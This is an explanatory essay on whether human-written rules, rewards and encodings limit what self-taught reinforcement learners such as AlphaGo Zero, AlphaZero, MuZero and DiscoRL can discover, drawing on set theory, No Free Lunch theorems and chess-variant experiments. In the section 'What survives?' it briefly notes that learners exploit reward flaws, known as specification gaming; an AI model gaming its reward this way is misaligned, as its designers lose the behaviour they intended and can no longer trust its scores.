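# Do human-written rules limit what AI can discover, and should AI write its own?

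## What does an AI that learns from scratch still receive from people?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scores higher. In 2017 two such programs, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, reached superhuman strength at board games without studying any human games. People had still written the games, the scoring and the format in which the programs received the board. Some researchers suspect that this human-written part limits what a program can discover, and some are building AI systems that write their own games, training worlds and problems. Both lines of work depend on knowing how much of a "from scratch" system came from people.

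### States, actions and rewards

The *learner* is the algorithm that improves through experience. It acts in an *environment*, the world or game that determines which situations can arise, which actions the learner may take and what each action leads to. Researchers usually describe the problem as a Markov decision process, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines as having five parts: states, actions, transitions, rewards and a discount factor. In chess, the states are the possible positions, the actions are the legal moves, and the transitions determine which position follows each move. In a game with dice, the transitions give the probability of each possible next position. The *reward* is the number the learner receives for what happens, and the learner tries to maximize the total.

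At each step the learner observes the state and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. The learner's way of choosing actions in each situation is its *policy*, written π. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward, for which *Of Mice and Machines* (2025), a comparison of real mice with reinforcement learners, has the usual formula:

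J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes while the learner follows π. The discount factor γ (gamma) makes later rewards count for less. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), only the immediate reward matters at γ = 0, and every future reward matters equally at γ = 1. With γ = 0.9, a maze exit worth 1 point counts for about 0.73 if it is three steps ahead and 0.35 if it is ten, so training favors the shorter route.

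The learner controls only π in this formula. Everything else comes from outside, and textbooks treat this as a matter of definition. *Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the learner the possible states and the set of actions at the start. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* requires the goal to be outside the learner's direct control. Otherwise, the learner could give itself the maximum reward and stop.

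### Self-play and AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul. Experts had expected grandmaster-level play to take at least another ten years, according to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026). AlphaGo began by imitating the moves of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Nature*, October 2017) describes how the program's successor, AlphaGo Zero, skipped this step and trained by *self-play*, in which a system supplies its own opponent, partner or problem-setter.

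Self-play is much older than DeepMind. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) traces it to the IBM researchers Arthur Samuel, who wrote a checkers program in the 1950s, and Gerald Tesauro, whose backgammon program reached expert level in the 1990s. The main attraction of self-play is that the program always faces an opponent of exactly equal strength. A small improvement often changes who wins against an equal opponent but rarely does against a far stronger or weaker one, so the program gets useful feedback at every level of skill.

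AlphaGo Zero's training repeats one loop:

1. A neural network, which starts with random settings, takes in a board position and puts out a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
2. Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a method of looking ahead by sampling. It plays out 1,600 short simulations, favouring moves that have scored well so far and moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried. The moves it visits most are usually much stronger than the network's first guess.
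3. The program plays both sides to the end, and the rules of Go decide the winner: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss.
4. Training nudges the network's move probabilities towards the search's choices and its estimate towards the actual winner. The improved network guides the next round of searches.

Step 4 reduces an error calculated without any human moves. The error is (z − v)² − **s** · log **p**, plus a small penalty on large network weights, where z is the actual result, v is the predicted result, **p** is the network's move probabilities and **s** is the search's move probabilities.

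After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within a day of starting to train. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days and 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 to 11. Master used the same learning and search algorithms but had started from human games and handcrafted features. During training, AlphaGo Zero found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer variants that were previously unknown. It learned "ladders", capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in training.

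In *AlphaGo Zero*, the post announcing DeepMind's result, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the technique was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". They were comparing the program with earlier versions that had learned from human games, and the results support the claim as it applies to human *examples*. But the Go that AlphaGo Zero mastered still included many human decisions, which the *Nature* paper lists.

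### What DeepMind supplied

Silver and colleagues list four pieces of Go knowledge built into their program. They sensibly count anything that someone would have to replace before the program could learn a different game.

- **The rules.** The program has a perfect copy of them. The search uses the copy to work out which position follows each move and who has won, and the program receives the set of legal moves in every position. Games stop when both players pass, or after 722 moves.
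- **The scoring.** Training games use Tromp-Taylor scoring, a version precise enough for a computer. Chinese, Japanese and Korean scoring can give no clear answer if a game stops before the players have settled their borders. The evaluation matches went back to Chinese rules.
- **The board encoding.** The network receives the position as a 19 × 19 image, and its internal layout matches that grid.
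- **The symmetry.** A Go position means the same thing after a rotation or a reflection. The programmers used this to turn each training position into eight, and they also rotated or reflected positions at random during search.

The test covers only knowledge specific to Go, so it leaves out much of what people supplied. DeepMind chose the tree search, and an optimisation procedure tuned its settings. The network design came from image recognition. People also chose the reward, which is +1 for any win, whether by half a point or by a large margin, so the program is not rewarded for winning by more.

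Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more general version that learned chess, shogi and Go separately with nearly identical settings. The researchers dropped the rotations and reflections, even for Go, because chess has no such symmetry. They also allowed for draws, which scored 0, instead of assuming that every game ends in a win or a loss. AlphaZero generated its games with the latest network, whereas AlphaGo Zero had used the best network so far and replaced it only when a newer one won more than 55% of a test match. The researchers also stopped tuning the search for each game, except for one setting that they scaled to the typical number of legal moves.

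AlphaZero still beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 at Go. The match doesn't isolate the effect of the symmetry, because AlphaZero trained on 21 million games and AlphaGo Zero on 4.9 million, and the extra experience may have made up for the missing knowledge. In chess, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none against Stockfish, the reigning computer champion.

Extending the system to games with more complex rules required a more elaborate encoding. For chess, the network receives 119 grids of numbers that cover each side's pieces over the last eight positions, the right to castle, how often a position has occurred, and how many moves have passed without progress. A separate format represents moves as 73 types from each of 64 squares, or 4,672 combinations, with the illegal ones blocked out. When Silver and colleagues replaced this structured format with a plain list, training slowed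 slightly and the final strength was almost the same.

Two years later, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented MuZero, which removed the copy of the rules that AlphaZero's search had used to find the next position, list the available moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero learned a substitute for all of this. One part of its network turns the board into an internal code, another predicts how a move changes that code and what reward follows, and the last predicts good moves and the likely result. The code only had to produce accurate predictions of rewards, results and the moves the search would choose, and did not have to resemble a board. In the paper's words, the program can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make its planning most accurate.

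MuZero used this learned model to match AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceed it at Go. The same algorithm set a new record across 57 Atari video games, where it received screen images, the score and a set of 18 actions.

According to the abstract, MuZero mastered the board games "without any knowledge of the game rules". That is nearly true of its search, but every game it played ran under the real rules. The environment supplied the legal moves at each actual turn and the result at the end. Schrittwieser and colleagues also kept AlphaZero's way of encoding the board, but for chess they lengthened the history from 8 positions to 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly. Chess is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, which is a hundred positions when both sides move. MuZero had to learn this rule, but someone who already knew it had decided how much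 history the network would receive.

| What people supplied | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero (board games) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules governing the actual game | yes | yes | yes |
| A copy of the rules for the search | yes | yes | no, learned |
| Legal moves | in every position, real or simulated | in every position, real or simulated | in the real position only |
| Reward | win +1, loss −1 | the same, with draws at 0 | as AlphaZero |
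| Board encoding | 19 × 19 grid of stones | grids, plus counters for special rules | similar grids, with a longer history in chess |
| Rotation and reflection | yes | no | no |
| Tree search | yes | yes | yes |

### Was the slate blank?

The *Nature* paper describes AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected within months. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats the abilities of any mind or machine as a function of four things:

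cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

The letters *a*, *r*, *k* and *e* stand for built-in algorithms, built-in formats for representing things, built-in knowledge, and experience. In a true blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero and *a* would be close to zero, with the rest left to *e*. AlphaGo Zero is not a blank slate in this sense. Its programmers wrote the tree search, which the system did not learn through play. They chose convolutional layers, a network design that recognises the same pattern wherever it occurs on the board. They also supplied the symmetry and the rules of the game.

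Marcus's sharpest comparison is between AlphaGo Zero and DeepMind's earlier Atari program, which received pixels, a score and the joystick moves, but had no rules, game-specific formats, symmetry tricks or tree search. If the Atari program could not have mastered Go, then AlphaGo Zero owed part of its success to what people had built in. Marcus had no test showing that the Atari program would fail, but he calls this a plausible assumption. He also suspects, without giving evidence, that DeepMind tried the experiment and did not publish the failure.

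The list compiled by Silver and colleagues is enough to prove Marcus right about the phrase itself, although their abstract excludes only domain knowledge "beyond game rules". Marcus also predicted that DeepMind was unlikely to do as well if it really took the human knowledge out, and the record on that is mixed. DeepMind removed the symmetry, which may have required more training games. In 2019 it removed the search's copy of the rules, and MuZero played no worse. Marcus had thought that one system for both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's existing programs, but MuZero managed both without the rules that AlphaZero had needed. All three board-game programs kept the tree search and the convolutional layers, however, so nothing in this series shows that a learner could do without them.

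Other parts of Marcus's argument are less convincing. He points out that the authors included Fan Hui, a European Go champion, and ten people from the first AlphaGo paper. Their expertise shows that the program contained human knowledge only if someone can say where that knowledge entered. Marcus also argues that AI in general would gain from more built-in structure, but he calls this the weaker half of his case because nobody had searched systematically for which kinds of built-in knowledge help across many problems.

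### Bias in the learner and bias in the specification

Marcus counts both the rules of Go and the convolutional layers as innate structure, but they affect what a program can discover in different ways. Removing the convolutional layers may make the program learn slowly or fail, but it doesn't change the best way to play Go, whereas changing how the game is scored might.

*Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020), a study of simulated walking, explains that a learned policy results from both the algorithm and the problem as embodied in the environment. Human assumptions can enter through either. *Learner bias*, which has nothing to do with unfairness, is an assumption built into the algorithm, such as the convolutional layers or the tree search. Every learner has some, since no algorithm is best for all problems, according to a 1996 theorem by David Wolpert that Marcus cites.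 *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the usual trade-off, in which strong assumptions can speed up learning but weaker ones can make the algorithm more general.

The *specification* is everything fixed before learning starts: the environment, the reward, and the form in which the learner sees and acts. *Specification bias* is the human assumptions in the specification, as distinct from any assumptions built into the learner. A specification usually leaves plenty of room for human assumptions. Engineers on real applications tend to design the whole decision process and not just its reward, according to *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and they can typically turn one task into several formal problems.

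The specification and the learner are not always easy to separate. The board encoding is part of the specification, but replacing AlphaZero's structured moves with a plain list changed little except speed, as a change to the learner might. MuZero's longer chess history had a more basic effect because it gave the learner facts it could not otherwise have acted on.

AlphaZero used the rules of chess in its search, and a separate copy of the rules ran the game. MuZero's search did without the rules, but they still ran the game, so MuZero had far less built-in knowledge than AlphaZero and played the same chess. It could find a better legal move than any human had, but it could not find a good move that the rules forbid or conclude that a draw ought to count for more than halfway between a win and a loss.

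Experience can expose a bad assumption in the learner, because a learner without it will eventually score higher, as AlphaGo Zero did against the network trained on human moves. The score can't expose a flaw in the specification this way, because it is part of the specification. To see what a rule contributes, someone has to change it and train again, as DeepMind later did with AlphaZero on altered versions of chess.

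## Why might human-written rules limit an unbiased learner, and is the argument sound?

AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, but it learned only the chess that people had defined. Some researchers expect human choices like this to put a ceiling on what AI can find, as David Silver and Richard Sutton have argued about agents that learn from human ratings. The general argument has four steps:

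1. Which policy counts as best depends on the specification.
2. People wrote the specification.
3. A learner can find only what the specification allows, and training keeps only what it rewards.
4. So even a perfect learner, with no human assumptions of its own, ends up with only what human choices allow and reward.

A perfect learner here means one that always finds the policy with the highest expected reward, however hard that policy is to find. The best policy depends on the specification, because a change to the rewards or transitions in the formula for J(π) may make a different policy best. People wrote the specifications for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero. The claim about what a learner can find needs more care, because a learner may miss a discovery for any of three reasons. The learner may be unable to express the discovery, the reward may not depend on it, or the learner may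 never reach it.

### One corridor, three failures

Imagine a program that learns to move along a corridor. It can step left or right, and it earns 1 point for reaching the far end, five steps away. There is a closed door in the wall beside its starting square.

Opening the door is **inexpressible** because the program has no "open door" action. The program may see the door in every observation, but no sequence of left and right steps leads through it. A larger network or a billion more attempts would make no difference, so someone has to add the action.

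**Unrewarded.** Now suppose that someone adds it, and that the room behind the door contains something people would love to know about but no points. The program will probably enter the room while it is still trying things at random. Doing so earns nothing and delays the point at the end of the corridor, which the discount factor makes less valuable with each step. With γ = 0.9, that point is worth 0.59 from five steps away, but only 0.48 if the program spends two extra steps on the door. Training therefore teaches the program to leave the door shut, even after it has found the room.

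**Unreached.** Finally, suppose the room leads to a passage with 20 two-way forks, and a program earns 100 points at the end if it takes the correct turn at every one. The specification now allows the discovery and rewards it generously. But random play gets all 20 turns right only about once in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, tries, and until that happens the program receives no signal that the points exist.

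A perfect learner would find the 100 points by definition, so the four-step argument covers only discoveries that can't be expressed or aren't rewarded. Real learners also miss things they could have reached, and the cause may be the learner or the specification. If a wrong turn sends the program back to the start immediately, a learner that remembers its mistakes needs at most 21 tries, because each failure rules out one wrong turn. If the passage gives no feedback until after the last fork, the best any learner can do is try the sequences without repeating one, which takes about 524,000 tries on average. With 40 forks instead of 20, it would take about 550 billion. Board-game programs that learn by self-play mostly avoid this problem, since almost every game of Go ends with a winner and a loser, which gives the program something to learn from.

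### A question that the rules cannot settle

Anyone looking at the corridor from outside can see that the program lacks an action. Mathematicians have proved that their own rules have a similar gap.

The example concerns sizes of infinity. Two infinite sets have the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. In the 1870s Georg Cantor showed that the real numbers (all the points on a line) outnumber the whole numbers. His *continuum hypothesis* is that no set of real numbers has a size in between. David Hilbert put it first on his list of problems for the twentieth century.

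Mathematicians normally work from the axioms known as ZFC, or Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* describes two results that together show these axioms leave Cantor's question open. In 1938 Kurt Gödel described a restricted universe of sets that satisfies every axiom and in which the hypothesis is true. In 1963 Paul Cohen found a way to enlarge a universe of sets so that the axioms still hold but the hypothesis is false. Anything provable from the axioms must be true in both universes, so the hypothesis can be neither proved nor refuted from them. Both results assume that ZFC is consistent, because anything can be proved from inconsistent axioms.

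A program that searches for proofs in ZFC can state the continuum hypothesis, much as the corridor program can see the door. It can even prove Gödel's and Cohen's results about what the axioms leave open. But no sequence of permitted steps proves or refutes the hypothesis itself, however fast the program runs.

Mathematicians can settle the continuum hypothesis only by changing the rules, and the answer depends on which change they make. If they add an axiom that Gödel's slimmed-down universe contains every set, the hypothesis becomes true. Asperó and Schindler (2025), in *Forcing axioms and the continuum problem*, survey a rival axiom called Martin's Maximum. Under that axiom the hypothesis is false, and there is exactly one size of infinity between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers.

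Mathematicians disagree about how to interpret this. Pluralists, including Cohen, held that the independence results were the answer, and that people may adopt either version since neither is the correct one. Gödel thought the axioms were incomplete. The set theorist Menachem Magidor agrees, saying in Quanta Magazine's *How Many Numbers Exist?* (2021) that "we must extend them to a richer axiom system". Asperó and Schindler also agree, but they think it would be ad hoc to adopt the hypothesis or its negation as an axiom without further justification. They want new axioms to meet general standards, such as compatibility with axioms that assert the existence of very large infinities. ZFC does not supply these standards, so people have to argue for them on other grounds.

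The same gap in the axioms can affect learning. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017), in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*, considered a learner that sees random samples from an unknown distribution over the real numbers and must name a finite set of numbers that captures nearly as much of the probability as any finite set could. Whether any rule can do this reliably depends on the size of the continuum, so ZFC cannot decide it. *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2019) objects that no algorithm solves the problem either way. The objection is a good one for anyone building software, because the "rules" in such proofs are arbitrary mathematical functions that a computer may be unable to run. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) acknowledge this in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*. Their learner sees only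 positive cases and makes no random choices, and they ask whether any learning rule exists for it, "even an uncomputable one". The example of the continuum hypothesis proves that rules can make an answer impossible to reach, but it is no evidence that this often matters in practice.

### How much room do fixed rules leave?

An obvious objection is that human-written rules leave far more room than any learner could use. In 2016, John Tromp finished counting the legal positions on a full-sized Go board and found about 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰. Even if all 29 million training games of the larger version of AlphaGo Zero had run to the 722-move limit, they would have contained about 21 billion positions, or one in every 10¹⁶⁰. So the rules were certainly not what stopped the program from finding more.

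Mathematics gave a more striking example in 2026. ZFC, a short, fixed list of rules, is enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics. In May, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. Within a week, human researchers had adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026). In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

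On October 6, the company released solutions to 372 long-standing problems at once. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that these included 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. A single model found most of the solutions from a single prompt, using an average of about three hours of computing for each.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the problems came from fields as different as geometry, probability and logic, and that 127 of the solutions came with code that guarantees their logical consistency. The papers proved some conjectures and disproved others. The result thezvi puts first is a major advance on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

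So human rules do not limit AI to a human level. But the results answer questions that people had already asked. OpenAI gave its agents about 4,000 problems and prompted them to resolve each one, even if it was "open".

Even a problem that looks ready-made can need human work before a machine can attempt it. Paul Erdős, the Hungarian mathematician who posed the unit distance problem, left hundreds of other problems, some of them ambiguously stated. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects them, worked out the most sensible version of each, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). His wording determined what would count as a solution, so he was writing specifications in the sense used here.

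The size of a space also doesn't show what it leaves out. There are infinitely many even numbers, for example, and none of them is odd. The Go count and the mathematics results show how much AI can find within the questions that people set, but they are weak evidence of what it would find if it could choose the questions.

Answering questions and asking them overlap somewhat, because a hard proof usually requires the solver to invent smaller questions. The technique behind the unit distance result also proved useful for a conjecture that OpenAI had not been working on. Still, the solver keeps a smaller question only if it helps answer the assigned one, so it treats unhelpful questions much as the corridor program treats a door with no points behind it.

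Many mathematicians care about what this selection loses. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) quotes Jordana Cepelewicz of Quanta, who says that people pose problems less for their answers than for the "interesting journeys" they represent, including new questions that nobody had thought to ask. Twenty-eight winners of the Fields Medal, mathematics' highest honour, warned in an open letter after the Navier–Stokes result that AI companies could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions. An AI that only answers questions also depends on people continuing to publish them, and The Week reports that researchers have stopped putting open conjectures at the end of their papers for fear that bots will scrape them.

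### Can any learner be free of bias?

The four-step argument is about a hypothetical learner that has no human assumptions and is limited only by its specification. Another objection is that a learner with no assumptions at all would learn nothing.

Tom Mitchell argued in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, that examples alone cannot settle what happens in cases the learner has not met. He defined bias as any basis for preferring one generalisation over another, apart from consistency with the examples. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small illustration. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another number in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, but these examples don't determine what it returns for 0.

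The three observations are consistent with 19¹⁶ functions, split equally among the 19 possible answers. Most people would guess 0, but the formula x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), reduced to its remainder after division by 19, also fits all three observations and gives 9. Choosing 0 relies on a preference for simple rules, which does not come from the data.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a related result about search, in which a program tests one option at a time and looks for good scores. They assume a finite number of options and possible scores, and they count only tests of new options. In symbols, for any two search methods *a* and *b*,

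Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

Here *f* is a problem, which assigns a score to every option, and *d* is the list of scores a method has obtained after *m* tests. The sum runs over every possible problem. When performance is averaged this way, all search methods do equally well, including random guessing.

A simple example with three doors shows why. Each door hides either 1 point or nothing, which makes eight possible arrangements. Two methods both start with door 1 and may open one more. The *clustering* method assumes that points are next to each other, so it tries door 2 after finding a point and skips to door 3 after finding nothing. The *alternating* method does the opposite.

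| Points behind doors 1, 2, 3 | Clustering method finds | Alternating method finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **8** | **8** |

Whatever is behind door 1, each remaining door hides a point in exactly half of the arrangements still possible, so the choice between them cannot affect the average. But if the arrangements 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1 never occur, the clustering method wins by 7 points to 5, because its assumption now matches the arrangements that do occur.

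The theorem allows some methods to be better than others in practice, though people often read it as ruling this out. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that for equally likely problems, the tie holds only if shuffling the options of any problem in the set always produces another problem in the set. The six remaining arrangements fail this test, because swapping doors 2 and 3 turns 0, 0, 1 into the excluded 0, 1, 0. Igel and Toussaint add that the kinds of problem people care about are unlikely to pass it. The theorem also doesn't imply that all learners are equally good at Go, because Go is one game, not an average over all possible games.

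Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, also rejects the idea that all problems are equally likely in reality. He gives every problem equal weight in an average to find out what a method's success depends on, and finds that it depends on how well the way the method searches fits the probability of each problem. Knowing that some problems are more common than others does not show which method suits them. Even choosing the method that did best on held-out data assumes such a fit, because over all possible problems, choosing the method that did worst would work equally well.

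One hopeful reply is that a single, very general assumption may be enough. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real data from very different fields share a simple structure, meaning that a short program could reproduce much of that data. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks still favoured the correct labels over random ones. Untrained language models with random settings also assigned higher probability to simpler sequences.

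This is good evidence that a learner doesn't need new human assumptions for every task. It doesn't show that a learner can work without any, because a preference for simplicity is a bias in Mitchell's sense. That preference also depends on a choice of language, as Ebtekar and colleagues point out, since a description that is short in one programming language can be long in another.

A learner can use experience to improve its assumptions, but it needs some bias to start with. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each born with a fixed table of answers to the 19 inputs in their number puzzle. Each day brings one input, and the creatures that answer wrongly die. If the first generation contains every possible table in equal numbers, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth, because selection removes the tables that have failed but leaves every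 possible answer to the next input equally common. The same reasoning applies when a learner moves from one whole problem to another. If every possible next problem is equally likely, earlier problems don't help the learner solve it.

*Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (Utgoff and Mitchell, 1982) describes a program meant to learn when a certain method of solving integrals applies. The method works for odd powers of the cosine, but the program's language had no term for "odd integer", so it could not express the right answer. When no available description fitted the examples, the program could conclude that its language was inadequate and derive the missing term by working backwards through a solved example.

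The rescue depended on definitions that people had supplied, including what counted as a solvable integral, and on examples, labelled by a trainer, that the program's language could not accommodate. The corridor program gets no such signal, because its score is perfectly consistent whether or not it can open the door.

The same reasoning applies to a machine that writes rules. An unbiased generator would draw evenly from all possible worlds, and a learner could train in a thousand of them without gaining any advantage in the next. A useful generator must therefore favour some worlds over others. This bias may come from its programmers, the human writing it trained on, or accidents of its code. Removing human assumptions therefore means replacing them with other assumptions, some of which may also come from humans.

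### What survives?

Neither objection refutes the core of the argument. A vast space of legal moves still excludes the illegal ones, and a learner without an "open" action cannot open a door, whether or not it has biases of its own. The argument is sound for discoveries that the specification cannot express. It needs a small correction for unrewarded discoveries, because a learner can stumble on one and people watching may notice it, even though training will not preserve it.

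However, the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Human-written rules can limit a learner without limiting it to human ideas, because they may allow a great deal that the people who wrote them never imagined. The inventors of Go did not foresee AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences, and learners often exploit flaws in a reward that its designers overlooked, a problem known as specification gaming.

The argument applies equally to rules written by any other author. If a machine writes the specification, a perfect learner will find only what the machine's choices allow and reward. The case for letting AI write its own rules therefore needs the further premise that people's specifications tend to leave out something valuable that a machine's would include. In the corridor example, the omission looks obvious only because the reader already knows about the door. In a real system, logic cannot establish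 whether the rules leave out anything valuable, and only experiments with changed rules can show it.

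## How much does the choice of environment change what is learned?

Finding out how a new rule would change chess used to take many people many years of play. AlphaZero can simulate decades of that play in about a day, because it needs only the rules. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, used it to compare ordinary chess with nine versions that each change one main rule. Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, co-wrote the paper and judged the resulting games.

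### Nine other kinds of chess

Two of the versions restrict castling, the move that brings the king to safety beside a rook. No-castling bans it completely, and No-castling (10) bans it for the first ten moves. Five versions change the pawns, which normally advance one square, or two on their first move. Pawn one square removes the double step, Semi-torpedo also allows it from the third rank, and Torpedo allows it anywhere. Pawn-back and Pawn-sideways let pawns step backwards and sideways, respectively. In Self-capture, players may take their own pieces. In Stalemate=win, a player who leaves the opponent with no legal move wins instead of drawing.

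The researchers trained a separate AlphaZero for each version, from scratch and with the same settings. Each then played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move. They added some randomness to the first 20 half-moves to stop the program from repeating the same game.

Torpedo, Semi-torpedo, No-castling and Stalemate=win produced fewer draws than ordinary chess at both speeds, while Pawn one square and Pawn-back produced the most. But every version had more draws when the program thought for longer, which suggests that perfect play would end in a draw in all of them. The draw rates may therefore show how hard each version is to play well, not what its rules make possible. For example, *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a later article on the same experiment, reports that counting stalemate as a win led to 2.4% fewer draws at one second per move and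 only 0.8% fewer at one minute.

The rules had a much larger effect on how the program played. To estimate what each piece is worth, Tomašev and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the result of a game from the piece counts alone:

predicted result = tanh(w₀ + w₁·pawns + w₂·knights + w₃·bishops + w₄·rooks + w₅·queens)

Here "knights" means the number of knights one side has minus the number the other has, and likewise for the other pieces. The tanh function keeps the output between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives the piece's value in pawns. For ordinary chess, these values are close to the ones beginners learn (3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen), so the method seems sound.

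| Version | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen | White's score at 1 second per move | Plausible openings (20 half-moves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 | 51.8% | 2.6 trillion |
| No-castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 | 53.3% | 1.0 trillion |
| Pawn one square | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 | 51.6% | 82,400 trillion |
| Torpedo | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 | 56.8% | 1.3 trillion |
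| Pawn-sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 | 52.8% | 685 trillion |

Pawns that move more freely are worth more, so the other pieces are worth less by comparison. In Pawn-sideways, AlphaZero often gives up a knight for two pawns, which is usually a bad trade in ordinary chess. The last column estimates how many opening sequences the trained network treats as reasonable. A stricter rule can leave a player with more good choices. Pawn one square has the fewest legal moves of any version but about 32,000 times as many plausible openings as ordinary chess, probably because inaccurate moves do less harm in a slower game.

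Changing the rules also changed the value of particular openings. In ordinary chess AlphaZero strongly favours the Berlin Defence for Black, but White's main reply is to castle, so that line is unavailable in variants without castling. The Chigorin Defence, slightly inferior in ordinary chess, seems to lose in Pawn-sideways, where White won every game in a small sample at one minute per move. AlphaZero also made sideways pawn moves in 99.6% of Pawn-sideways games, and they made up 11.4% of all moves.

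Kramnik found some of the Pawn-sideways patterns "alien". Strong players plan around permanent weaknesses in the opponent's pawns, and Pawn-sideways has none, because players can always rearrange their pawns. He thought No-castling potentially exciting and Stalemate=win a minor change. He had campaigned for No-castling in 2019, so his approval isn't independent, but others have taken up the idea. At a No-castling tournament in Chennai in January 2020, 89% of games had a winner, and several of the variants are now playable online.

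These results confirm the first step of the argument about human rules, that the best policy depends on the specification. They also include a clear case of an inexpressible discovery, since no amount of training on ordinary chess would produce a sideways pawn move. But the original AlphaZero didn't miss anything about chess, because tactics with sideways pawns are facts about another game. Similarly, a score of 57% for White in Torpedo is no better or worse than 52% in ordinary chess. To show that a specification has held a learner back, an experiment needs a test independent of the specifications it compares.

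### A learning rule found in 57 games and another found in 103

DeepMind's DiscoRL comes closer to providing such a test. AlphaZero learned how to play, but people had written the procedure by which it learned. DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) presented in *Nature*, learns much of that procedure as well. Its learning rule is itself a neural network, called the *meta-network*, and the system improves it as follows:

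1. The meta-network starts with random settings, so at first it is useless as a learning rule.
2. A large population of agents starts to play, each in its own game. Besides choosing actions, each agent puts out predictions. Some have a fixed meaning, such as the reward to expect after an action, and others are lists of numbers with no assigned meaning.
3. The meta-network takes in a short stretch of play, including the agent's outputs, the rewards and whether the game ended. It puts out targets, which are the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should move towards.
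4. Each agent adjusts its own network to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
5. The system measures how well the adjusted agents play and calculates which small change to the meta-network would have made them play better. It makes that change and returns to step 3.
6. When the search is over, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch, including in games that played no part in the search.

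The calculation in step 5 has two parts, which *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's guide to the *Nature* article, writes as

∇J(η) ≈ E[ (∇_η θ) (∇_θ J(θ)) ]

Here η stands for the meta-network's settings, θ for an agent's settings, and J for the agent's expected reward. The first bracket measures how a small change in the learning rule would have changed the agent. The second measures how much that change in the agent would have changed its expected reward. Multiplying them gives the effect of the learning rule on expected reward, even though the meta-network never plays a game.

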